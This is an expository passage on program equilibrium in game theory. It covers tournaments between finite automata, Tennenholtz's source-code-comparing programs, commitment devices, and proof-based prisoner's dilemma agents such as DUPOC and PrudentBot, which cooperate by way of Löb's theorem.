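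How much this depends on size is debatable. A player with a huge program could also submit the four-state machine, and would do just as well against an opponent who adapts. Gilboa and Samet argue that an unlimited player has no reason to do this, since its dominant strategy is at least as good against any given automaton. But the other player may choose a different automaton if it expects to face an inflexible machine, so a reputation for being limited can be valuable. It is risky for both players to seek that reputation, because two copies of the four-state machine never leave their first states and earn only 1 each.

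### Testing every small machine

The theorems are about limits as machines become large. Very small machines are few enough to test one by one, as Stephen Wolfram did in *Games between Programs* in June 2026. There are 64 ways to specify a two-state machine for a game with two actions, but many behave identically, leaving 22 distinct machines. The 5,832 three-state specifications give 956 distinct machines. Wolfram played them against each other in matching pennies and ranked them by average payoff across all opponents.

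The best two-state machine averaged about 0.151 against all 22 two-state machines, and the best three-state machine averaged 0.593 against the same opponents. The best four-state machine won completely against 16 of them.

Wolfram then looked for a good ten-state machine by making random changes and keeping each one that didn't lower the average payoff. This produced a machine that eventually wins every round against every two-state opponent. Different opponents send it into different parts of its state graph, much as in Ben-Porath's machine that identifies its opponent. Ben-Porath's construction would use two states for each of the 22 opponents, or 44 in all, compared with ten here. Wolfram's machine averaged 0.603 against the 956 three-state machines but didn't beat all of them.

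The prisoner's dilemma results differed from those of Axelrod's tournaments. Grim had the highest average among the two-state machines, and tit for tat was well down the list. One reason is that a complete list includes many machines that nobody would submit to a tournament. One, for example, defects in the first round and then cooperates forever, whatever the opponent does. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which differ from Wolfram's but have the same structure, grim averages 5 against this machine and tit for tat averages 3. Against a machine that alternates between cooperating and defecting, grim averages 3 and tit for tat 2.5. Tit for tat does worse because it goes back to cooperating with opponents that would never have retaliated if it had kept defecting.

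The rankings also depend on the length of the game and on whether machines are ranked by mean or median payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, Grim took the lead only after 13 rounds, and the three-state machines reached their final order only after more than 500. In matching pennies, a different three-state machine came first when the ranking used the median instead of the mean. Against exactly half of its opponents, that machine eventually won every round.

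Wolfram also asked whether winning machines behave in more complicated ways, measuring complexity by the compressed size of a machine's record of play. He found no strong link among the three-state machines in matching pennies. But among strategies based on cellular automata, which repeatedly update a row of cells by a fixed local rule, the more successful ones tended to behave more simply.

A machine's average score against all machines measures how well it does against an opponent who picks from the list uniformly at random. In an equilibrium, a player instead has to do as well as possible against the opponent's actual strategy, which may be very different. The machine that averages 0.151 in matching pennies loses every round to a two-state machine designed to beat it. If both players can use any two-state machine and may randomise, the game is symmetric, so each averages 0 in equilibrium.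 Wolfram saw similar instability when two four-state machines evolved against each other and took turns winning.

A low average doesn't rule out an equilibrium either. Two tit-for-tat machines are an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma because steady cooperation is a best reply to tit for tat, regardless of how tit for tat does against the other 21 machines on the list.

The ten-state machine's perfect record is more informative than any average because it covers every two-state opponent. A player who can use that machine is guaranteed an average payoff of 1 in matching pennies, however the two-state player randomises, and so gets 1 in every equilibrium.

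## Programs that compare source code: Tennenholtz's theorem

A program that reads the history of play may need many rounds to identify its opponent's program. The programs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem for one-shot games read the opponent's code instead, and only check whether it is identical to their own.

### A language without loops

Tennenholtz's language has very few commands. A program can store a mixed action in a variable, branch with IF, THEN and ELSE, and finish with the command DO, followed by a list of probabilities. In the prisoner's dilemma, DO(1, 0) means "cooperate", DO(0, 1) means "defect", and DO(0.6, 0.4) means "cooperate with probability 0.6". The language has no loops, so every program halts. A valid program must reach a DO command on every branch.

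The conditions after IF can only test whether two things are equal. A program can refer to the text of each player's program as P1, P2 and so on, to its own text as MYPROGRAM, and to the number of the player who submitted it as MYINDEX. It can't run the opponent's code or search it for a particular command. In a two-player game, it can only check whether the opponent's text matches its own. It can therefore play at most four different mixed actions, one for each combination of player number and match or mismatch.

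This restriction avoids a paradox that affects looser conditional promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. The prisoner's dilemma has the same problem. If both players promise to match the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the promises. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions fits.

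A promise that depends on the other program's text always has a definite result, because neither text changes after the players submit their programs. Tennenholtz defines the language with a formal grammar, which fixes in advance which texts count as programs.

### How a program can contain a test for itself

The keyword MYPROGRAM works because the computer that runs the programs also holds them as files. Tennenholtz traces this dual use of programs, as instructions to carry out and as data to read, to John von Neumann's 1945 report on the EDVAC computer.

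A program can recognise itself even in a language without such a keyword. It can't contain a full copy of its own text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. Howard avoids this by writing the program as a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check whether the opponent's text is the quoted passage without the quotation marks, followed by the same passage with them, which is true only of the program's own text.

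Howard's BASIC version has 37 lines: 18 instructions, 18 lines of data that repeat those instructions, and a final END. The program goes through its data twice while reading the opponent's code. On the first pass it compares each line of that code with the stored instruction, and on the second with the same instruction preceded by the word DATA. It reports that the opponent is a different program as soon as a line doesn't match.

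Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that for any computable rule f(e, x), there is a program with code number e that outputs f(e, x) on every input x. A programmer using any general-purpose language can therefore design a program as if its own text were available to it, and can use that text for much more than recognition. Nakayama (2000), in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, uses the theorem to prove, without writing one out, that self-recognising players exist.

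### Cooperation in a single round

The copy-check program for the prisoner's dilemma is "if P1 = P2, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both players submit it, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player submits a different text, the opponent's program defects, and the deviator earns 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium.

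The proof holds for any deviating program, however sophisticated, because the program's text determines the opponent's response before the program can act.

Copy-check programs also do well in a mixed population. Howard imagined a tournament with five of them and five programs that always defect, in which every program plays each of the others once. With the usual payoffs, each defector earns 9 points. Each copy-check program earns 3 points from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 17.

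Howard points out that the method doesn't require identical programs. A programmer could write two different programs that cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves. Howard offers this as a reply to the possible objection that two players with the same program are really one player, and so face no dilemma.

### The general program, line by line

Tennenholtz's theorem covers any finite game and any number of players. All the players submit the same text, which contains a target (the mixed action each player should take) and a set of punishments. Suppose two players of the prisoner's dilemma agree that player 1 will always cooperate and player 2 will cooperate with probability 0.6. Player 1's expected payoff is then 1.8 and player 2's is 3.8. The table gives the program, with each pair of nested IF commands written as one.

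| Line | Purpose |
|---|---|
| X(1, 2) := (0, 1) | If player 1 deviates, player 2 defects |
| X(2, 1) := (0, 1) | If player 2 deviates, player 1 defects |
| X(1, 1) := (1, 0) | Player 1's target is to cooperate |
| X(2, 2) := (0.6, 0.4) | Player 2's target is to cooperate with probability 0.6 |
| If MYINDEX ≠ 1 and P1 ≠ MYPROGRAM, DO(X(1, MYINDEX)) | Punish player 1 for submitting a different text |
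| If MYINDEX ≠ 2 and P2 ≠ MYPROGRAM, DO(X(2, MYINDEX)) | Punish player 2 for submitting a different text |
| DO(X(MYINDEX, MYINDEX)) | Otherwise, play this player's part of the target |

The two players' programs have identical texts but can act differently because MYINDEX is 1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. When player 1's copy runs, it skips the check on player 1, finds that player 2's text matches, and cooperates. When player 2's copy runs, it finds that player 1's text matches, skips the check on itself, and randomises. If player 1 replaces the program with one that always defects, player 2's copy finds the mismatch and defects too. Player 1 then earns 1 instead of 1.8, so even the exploited player has no reason to deviate.

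In games like matching pennies, the stored punishment is a mixed action, such as a fair coin toss.

With n players, the program stores n target actions and n(n − 1) punishments, one for each pair of deviator and punisher. It checks the players in order and punishes the first one whose text differs from its own. This is enough for a Nash equilibrium, but two players who deviate together may gain.

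### The folk theorem and its limit

The resulting theorem is that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it with independent mixed actions and it gives each player at least their threat point. All such payoffs can arise in equilibrium when the players submit the general program. No other payoffs can. In a two-player game, this is because each player can always submit a program that plays a mixed action guaranteeing their threat point whatever the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, that program always defects.

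In the prisoner's dilemma, players who randomise independently can still achieve every feasible pair of expected payoffs by varying their probabilities of cooperating. For example, they can average 2.5 each by both cooperating with probability 0.634, instead of taking turns exploiting each other. A single round between code-reading programs can therefore produce every payoff that the folk theorem allows in the infinitely repeated game, including the many that were ruled out when automata were penalised for having more states.

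In other games the requirement matters. Kalai and colleagues describe one in which two players each choose to fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, neither gets anything. Suppose each fights with probability p. Their expected payoff is

2p² + 10p(1 − p) = 10p − 8p²,

which is highest at p = 5/8, where it equals 3 1/8. If the players could let one coin toss decide who gives way, they would expect 5 each. Independent randomising can't achieve this because they sometimes both fight or both give way.

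### Sharing a lottery

Kalai and colleagues solve this problem by having the players randomise when they choose their programs. They replace programs with abstract "commitment devices", which specify an action for each device the opponent might choose. Each device in their proof consists of a target (any probability distribution over the game's outcomes), a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action.

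If both players name the same target, the fractional part of the sum of their two numbers determines the outcome. Suppose the target is an equal chance of either player giving way, and a fractional part below 0.5 means that player 2 does. If the players submit 0.83 and 0.41, the sum is 1.24 and the fractional part is 0.24, so player 1 fights and player 2 gives way. If one player's number is uniformly random, the fractional part is too, whatever number the other submits, so neither player can bias the lottery as long as the other chooses at random. Fortnow's programs with random bits use the same principle.

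If the targets differ, both players use their fallback actions. In equilibrium, each player has drawn the fallback action at random from the mixed action that punishes the opponent most severely, so a player who names a different target can expect a payoff no higher than their threat point. With these devices, the players can achieve every feasible payoff pair at or above the threat points in any finite two-player game, including payoff pairs that require correlated actions.

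The result depends on the random choice among devices, which correlates the players' actions. Tennenholtz considers only equilibria in which each player settles on a single program, so they lack this correlation, even though his programs can output mixed actions and these devices output only definite ones.

The proof requires that no device can respond to the opponent's random number or fallback action. A device that could read them could choose its own number to win the lottery, or wait for a mismatch and beat the fallback action. Kalai and colleagues exclude such devices, but they also suggest practical ways to hide the information. The players could submit their numbers in sealed envelopes, or each could publish a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. The lottery would then depend on whether the two numbers have equally many prime factors, which nobody can feasibly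 tell until the players reveal the factors of the numbers they built.

Participation is voluntary in their model. A player can always ignore the devices and choose an ordinary action, and the opponent's device has no information about which action that will be. The theorem therefore doesn't require anyone to force the players to make conditional commitments.

The method also extends to games with more players, where it can make punishments more severe. In the earlier three-player game, a joint lottery would make the third player lose half the time, compared with only a quarter when the punishers randomise separately, as Tennenholtz's do.

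Conditional commitments can replace communication. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and two players must both go to the right place to dig it up. Each player lives in a different one of these places and knows whether the treasure is there. If they can't communicate, they find it at most two thirds of the time. With commitment devices, a player who has the treasure at home commits to staying there. A player without the treasure at home commits to visiting the other's home if the other has committed to staying, and otherwise to going to the third place. They then always meet at the treasure.

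*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) generalises the commitment theorem to games with private information. The equilibrium payoffs are those that are feasible, give no player a reason to misrepresent what they know, and give each player at least their threat point given that knowledge. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* also lets players disclose private information conditionally. In some examples, this makes an efficient outcome possible when unconditional disclosure would not.

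### How long the program has to be

The general program stores n² mixed actions. With s actions to choose from, a mixed action needs s − 1 probabilities, because the last one is whatever remains. If each probability takes b bits, the program needs about

n²(s − 1)b bits

for its numbers, plus the length of its fixed instructions. For a given number of players, the length of the instructions is a constant that depends on the language.

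| Players | Actions each | Bits per probability | Bits of stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 360 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 18,000 |

Even the last program stores little more than two kilobytes of numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma, 40 bits are enough to describe any target and its punishments to within a small rounding error.

Tennenholtz notes that real computers store probabilities with limited precision but doesn't work out the consequences. A program that stores each probability in ten bits can represent 1,024 values. If these are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, rounding to the nearest one changes a probability by at most 1/2,046. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the opponent's probability of cooperating changes a player's payoff by at most four times as much, and changing the player's own probability changes it by at most twice as much.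 Rounding both probabilities therefore changes a payoff by at most 6/2,046, or about 0.003.

The punishment in this game is to defect with certainty, which needs no rounding, so the threat point remains 1. Any target that gives both players at least 1.003 is therefore still an equilibrium after rounding, and rounding changes each player's payoff by at most 0.003. Each additional bit of precision adds four bits to the program and roughly halves the error.

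If the punishments are mixed actions, the target also has to allow for rounding. With the same 1,024 probabilities, a punisher in matching pennies can't toss an exactly fair coin, since the closest available probabilities are 511/1,023 and 512/1,023. A deviator can use the difference to gain an average of 1/1,023. No target in matching pennies can allow for this error, because whatever one player wins, the other loses. So there is no equilibrium in which each player submits a single program. The players can restore equilibrium if each tosses a fair coin before submitting, to choose between a program that always shows heads and one that always shows tails.

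As the cap tightens, the general program first loses precision in its probabilities and then no longer fits. The copy-check program may still fit, because the only probabilities it stores are 0 and 1. In Tennenholtz's language, without optional spaces, it takes 40 characters, while the program that always defects takes 13. A cap of 20 characters leaves no room for a comparison, so every program ignores its opponent. The game is then the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

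Capping just one player this tightly also prevents cooperation. If player 1's program ignores its input, player 2 always does better by defecting against it, and player 1 then does better by defecting too. Both players therefore need enough code to make their cooperation conditional. If the language has no keyword for a program's own text, Howard's method roughly doubles the length of the instructions.

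A low cap supported cooperation between automata in games with a known end, but here it can prevent cooperation, which requires programs of a minimum length. Raising the cap never destroys a copy-check equilibrium, because the added programs all have different texts and copy-check programs punish them all in the same way.

### One extra space

The main objection to copy-check programs is that they are brittle. If two players intend to submit the same program but one of them adds a space or renames a variable, the texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3. Howard noted in his original article that small variations on his BASIC program produce different "types", each of which cooperates only with programs of its own type.

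A program with ten places where an extra space makes no difference to the computer has 1,024 versions that differ only in spacing. Two players who choose among them at random submit the same version with probability 1/1,024, so their average payoff is about 1.002. Each version is in equilibrium with itself, so the players have no theoretical reason to prefer one over another.

The players may also disagree about which program to use. Player 2 prefers the one that gives payoffs of 1.8 to player 1 and 3.8 to player 2, while player 1 prefers one in which they cooperate equally. If each submits their preferred program, the texts differ and both defect.

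Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to choosing a contract in an estate agent's office. The buyer and seller can each sign any of many contracts, but a sale takes place only if they sign the same one. They are unlikely to do so without talking first, but if they can talk, even without making binding promises, they will probably agree on a contract. This seems a reasonable defence of copy-check programs for players who can agree on a published text in advance, but it doesn't help programs whose authors have never been in contact.

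Even a rewrite that ordinary programmers would consider harmless can leave a program's user worse off than mutual defection. Suppose a player uses software to tidy up the code of Howard's program without changing its response to any input. The original cooperates only with its own text, so the tidied version also cooperates only with the original text. When the two versions play each other, the tidied version cooperates and gets 0, while the original defects and gets 5. Nakayama calls a program like the tidied version "self-sacrificing" and proves that one exists for every self-recognising program.

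In Nakayama's remedy, the programmer lists some instructions that have no effect, and the program cooperates with any text that differs from its own only by having instructions from the list added at the end. Infinitely many texts pass this test, and they all behave identically, so accepting them creates no opportunity for exploitation.

A program can't extend this tolerance to every text that produces the same behavior. Rice's theorem implies that no program can always determine whether two programs respond identically to every input. However many harmless differences programmers list, some equivalent programs will always fail the test.

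Howard suggested comparing only the part of the code that a program uses to play the prisoner's dilemma. Two programs could then differ in everything else and still cooperate. But the test must check that the opponent uses that part. If it only checks that the part is present, an opponent can include it, never run it, and defect. Howard mentions a similar weakness in the green-beard effect, where a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them help others who have the label. A mutant that has the label but doesn't help can exploit the rest.

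### Conditions on behaviour instead of text

van der Hoek and colleagues proposed an early alternative that dispenses with comparing texts. Ideally, a program would cooperate if the opponent's program had the same meaning as its own, but no general method can check this. They therefore use a much simpler language, in which strategies are decision trees and each branch has a logical condition on what the players do. A player can submit the condition "I cooperate if and only if the other player cooperates", and it makes no difference how the player words it. "I cooperate unless the other player defects" has exactly the same effect.

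Because these conditions refer to actions, the paradox of the two shops returns. Van der Hoek and colleagues deal with it by looking for "coherent" outcomes, in which every player's action satisfies that player's own condition.

| Player 1 cooperates if and only if | Player 2 cooperates if and only if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 cooperates | both cooperate; both defect |
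| player 2 cooperates | player 1 defects | none |
| always | player 1 cooperates | both cooperate |
| never | player 1 cooperates | both defect |

A player who uses the matching condition can never cooperate against a defector, because that outcome would violate the condition. This gives the same protection as the copy-check program without requiring identical code. But if both players use the condition, mutual defection satisfies it just as well as mutual cooperation. The condition doesn't depend on payoffs, so it provides no reason to choose the better outcome.

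For this to become a program equilibrium, the rules would have to specify what happens when several outcomes are coherent or none is. Suppose the rules select mutual cooperation whenever it is coherent, and mutual defection when no outcome is. Two players with matching conditions then earn 3 each. A player who switches to always defecting, or to doing the opposite of the other player, gets 1. The pair is an equilibrium under these rules. If the rules instead selected mutual defection whenever it was coherent, the same conditions would produce no cooperation.

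van der Hoek and colleagues prove that there is exactly one coherent outcome if the players' decisions don't depend on each other in a circle. This is the case, for example, when every condition refers only to past moves. But two players who each cooperate only if the other does have conditions that form a circle, so the guarantee doesn't cover the one-shot cooperation that the approach is meant to explain.

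With more players, coherent outcomes can be harder to find. Suppose five people vote. Three vote yes if and only if a majority does, and the other two vote yes if and only if everyone does. There are three coherent outcomes: everyone votes yes, no one does, or only the first three do. In general, deciding whether a set of strategies has any coherent outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

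Later programs compute a definite action, either by searching for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, as in the forum post *loebian cooperation version 2*, or by simulating the opponent, as in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018).

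## Programs that cooperate when they can prove cooperation

The copy-check program defects against a harmless rewrite of itself because it checks only whether the opponent's text matches its own. A program could instead work out what the opponent's code will do. For example, it could search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise.

Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two programs of this kind cooperate with each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named the program FairBot and built a general theory around it. The program is also called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which is less ambiguous because a simulation-based program is also called FairBot.

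### What a proof guarantees

A formal proof is a list of statements in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. The axioms in this work are usually those of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. Since programs and proofs are finite texts, we can encode them as numbers and write statements like "program X cooperates when it receives program Y" in the language of Peano arithmetic.

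A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. DUPOC cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates, so if the system is sound, the opponent really does cooperate. DUPOC therefore can't be exploited. (If the axioms were contradictory, the system would prove every statement, and DUPOC would cooperate with everyone.)

DUPOC's behavior against simple opponents is easy to work out. It defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof that the program will cooperate. If the opponent always cooperates, there is a short proof of this, so DUPOC cooperates too.

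No opponent can earn more than 3 against DUPOC. If DUPOC cooperates, the opponent also cooperates and earns 3. If DUPOC defects, the opponent earns at most 1. Therefore, if two DUPOC programs cooperate with each other, they form a program equilibrium.

### Why two copies cooperate

In a series of talks described in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty whether the two programs would cooperate or defect. After five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95 percent guessed that the searches for a proof would fail and the programs would defect. They usually reasoned that a proof would have to show that the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on without end.

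Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that this guess is wrong. It applies to any proof system that includes Peano arithmetic:

If the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P.

Everything a sound system proves is true, but the system generally can't prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can prove anyway.

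Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P had a proof, each program could find a proof that its opponent cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. This implication follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove it. Löb's theorem then implies that P has a proof. The programs find the proof and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself, much as a program can contain its own text. For two DUPOC programs, the proof goes as follows.

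1. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. A computer can check it, and a record of the check is a proof that Ψ has a proof. Combining this with Ψ itself gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs would find that proof and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.
4. The last sentence of step 3 is Ψ, so steps 2 and 3 are a proof of Ψ.
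5. Ψ therefore has a proof, and by step 3 both programs cooperate.

DUPOC cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. Two such programs would both defect if neither found a proof, but a consistent system cannot prove that they defect. To do so, it would have to prove that some statement has no proof. A contradictory system proves everything, so this would amount to proving that the system is free of contradictions. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself. The forum post *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the same explanation for this asymmetry between cooperation and defection.

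### Different code and different axioms

Barasz and colleagues repeat the argument for two separate implementations, so the programs don't have to be identical. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The first program's code makes A true if B has a proof, and the second's makes B true if A has a proof. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so it would make both true. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof.

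Differences in spacing, variable names or even programming language therefore don't matter, as long as the system can prove these two facts about the code. This deals with the main objection to copy-check programs.

The programs can cooperate even if they use different axioms, as long as both proof systems can prove everything that some shared system proves and Löb's theorem works in the shared system. In an extreme example from Barasz and colleagues, one program uses the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other uses the axiom that it is inconsistent. They still cooperate, because they need only the axioms they share. However, the second program's axiom is almost certainly false, so that program loses its protection against exploitation.

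### Computing the outcome without searching for proofs

DUPOC earns 3 against a program that always cooperates, when it could earn 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They compare DUPOC's situation to that of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could in principle mutate and make the person much sicker, and one can set the payoffs so that not mutating counts as "cooperating", but nobody would think the person owed the virus anything in return.

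Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot earns 5 against an unconditional cooperator, cooperates with itself and with DUPOC, and can't be exploited.

For the second proof, PrudentBot can also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption to recognise DUPOC as a suitable partner. DUPOC defects against a defector because its proof search fails, and Peano arithmetic alone can't prove that a search fails.

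PrudentBot and DUPOC are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on which statements are provable about how the opponent acts toward the agent or toward simpler modal agents. The name comes from modal logic, which adds symbols for notions such as "necessarily" to ordinary logic. Here the added symbol, □, means "it is provable that", so DUPOC's rule becomes "cooperate exactly when □(the opponent cooperates with me)".

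In this form, a computer can work out the outcome without searching for proofs. It evaluates the rules level by level, starting from 0. At each level, "X is provable" counts as true if X is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every claim of provability counts as true there. After finitely many levels the answers stop changing, and the final answer is what the program does.

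| Program and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC against DUPOC | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| DUPOC against a program that always defects | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot against DUPOC | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot against a program that always cooperates | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |

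When DUPOC meets DUPOC, both cooperate at level 0, so at level 1 each one's cooperation counts as provable and both cooperate again, as they do at every later level. Against a program that always defects, DUPOC defects from level 1 onward because the opponent's cooperation is false at level 0. PrudentBot takes one level longer to defect against a program that always cooperates because its extra assumption, that no contradiction is provable, is false at level 0.

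Two of the paper's authors wrote a program to check its results this way. Critch and colleagues describe the method as fast enough for tournaments between dozens of modal agents.

The logic also shows why PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. DUPOC and an unconditional cooperator both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so the first condition doesn't distinguish them. Barasz and colleagues prove that any modal agent whose action depends only on how the opponent behaves toward it, and that provably cooperates with DUPOC, must also cooperate with the unconditional cooperator.

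No modal agent does best against every opponent. For any two that behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with one that always defects. PrudentBot earns 1 against TrollBot, while a program that always cooperates earns 3. Barasz and colleagues argue that opponents like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they have no formal definition of "natural" that would exclude such opponents.

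### A limit on the length of proofs

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) points out that DUPOC without a limit on proof length isn't really a program, because no program can always determine whether a statement has a proof. A real version, DUPOC(k), checks proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them proves that the opponent cooperates. DUPOC(10), for example, always defects, because no such proof fits in ten characters.

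The budget brings back the worry about circular reasoning. DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself only if a proof of at most k characters shows that it will, and that proof is about a program that itself examines proofs of up to k characters. Löb's original theorem guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't bound its length.

*A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) provides the missing guarantee. The form needed here concerns a statement P(k) about the number k, such as "DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself". Suppose the system can prove, for all k above some number, that if P(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then P(k) is true. Then P(k) has a proof of at most k characters for every k above some threshold. When the budget is above that threshold, the two programs find the proof and cooperate.

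The proof can be short because it consists of a general argument about all large values of k and a few lines that apply it to one value. It doesn't list or check the candidates that the program will examine. The general argument has a fixed length, and the remaining lines include k, which takes only about log k characters to write in ordinary notation.

Suppose, for illustration, that the general argument takes 50,000 characters and that each digit of k adds another 1,000.

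| Budget k | Digits in k | Length of the proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 55,000 | proof too long, both defect |
| 100,000 | 6 | 56,000 | both cooperate |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10 | 60,000 | both cooperate |

So k must exceed a constant plus a multiple of log k, which holds for all large enough k. The theorem doesn't give the threshold, because the threshold depends on the details of the proof system.

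Logicians had already studied the lengths of such proofs. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, a post on Critch's website, explains that Pavel Pudlák's results didn't quite apply, because the code of these programs mentions the length of the proofs about them.

DUPOC cooperates with many programs besides its own variants. Roughly, it cooperates with any opponent that always cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. Programs that randomize can also cooperate in this way. Critch and colleagues consider a program that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. The probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90 percent when q is 95 percent.

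### Some surprising pairings

CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Because its proof system is sound, it never defects against a program that cooperates with it, though other programs can exploit it. CUPOD(10), which checks only proofs of up to ten characters, cooperates with a program that always defects, because even the proof that this program defects is longer. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

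Two CUPOD programs defect against each other once their budget is large enough, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC. The argument is the same as for DUPOC, with the actions exchanged. If there were a short proof that both defect, both would find it and defect, so by the bounded form of Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues infer that two organisations might stop cooperating when they become more transparent, if they cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection.

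CIMCIC, for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent", cooperates if it finds a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. CIMCIC also cooperates with DUPOC, and Oesterheld shows that it cooperates with the version of PrudentBot that has no proof budget.

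*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* gives a simpler argument that covers CIMCIC playing against DUPOC. If CIMCIC cooperates, it must have found a proof of its condition, and a record of checking that proof is itself a proof that CIMCIC cooperates. DUPOC would find this second proof and cooperate. So CIMCIC's cooperation implies DUPOC's, which is the condition CIMCIC needs to prove. Both programs therefore cooperate. The argument requires DUPOC to have the larger budget, because the record of a check is longer than the proof it checks. It also wouldn't work if a program in CIMCIC's place could cooperate without finding a proof.

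### When mirror images meet

Swapping the two actions in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD, which suggests that the two should take opposite actions when they meet with the same budget. DUPOC can't be exploited, so it would have to defect while CUPOD cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjectured this outcome but listed it as an open problem, because the proof system may not treat the two actions symmetrically. For instance, if it represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, a statement about one program might have a slightly shorter proof than the corresponding statement about the other, and with a fixed budget, a difference of one character can decide whether a search succeeds.

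In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by specifying a symmetric proof system. It consists of Peano arithmetic, two symbols for the actions, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. If we exchange the two action symbols throughout a proof, we get another valid proof of the same length.

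Sentences in this system also need a special way to name programs. Duclaux and colleagues name each program by an expression that contains the action symbols, so that exchanging the symbols turns the name of DUPOC into the name of CUPOD. If a sentence referred to DUPOC by an ordinary code number, the exchange would leave the number unchanged, and the new sentence would still be about DUPOC.

When the two programs meet, DUPOC looks for a proof of "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC", and CUPOD looks for a proof of "DUPOC defects against CUPOD". The statements are mirror images, so the searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate while CUPOD defected, which soundness rules out. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and earns 5, while CUPOD cooperates and earns 0.

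This holds for every budget, but only in a symmetric proof system. In other proof systems, soundness still protects DUPOC, but one search might succeed without the other, and then both programs would cooperate or both would defect.

Duclaux and colleagues also found an error in the earlier paper's treatment of DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates. DIMCID defects against every opponent once its budget is large enough, but Critch and colleagues had stated in an exercise that DIMCID and a program that always cooperates would both cooperate.

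In logic, a conditional statement with a false "if" part counts as true. So if DIMCID defects, "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" is true whatever the opponent does. A proof that DIMCID defects can therefore be extended by a few lines into a proof of its condition, and DIMCID defects when it finds that proof. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID defects. This also settles another of the open problems, because DUPOC has to defect against a program that always defects.

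The table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column when both have the same large budget.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DUPOC | CUPOD | CIMCIC | DIMCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| CUPOD | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | unknown | 1 |
| CIMCIC | 3 | 1 | 3 | unknown | 3 | 1 |
| DIMCID | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Checking the theory by machine

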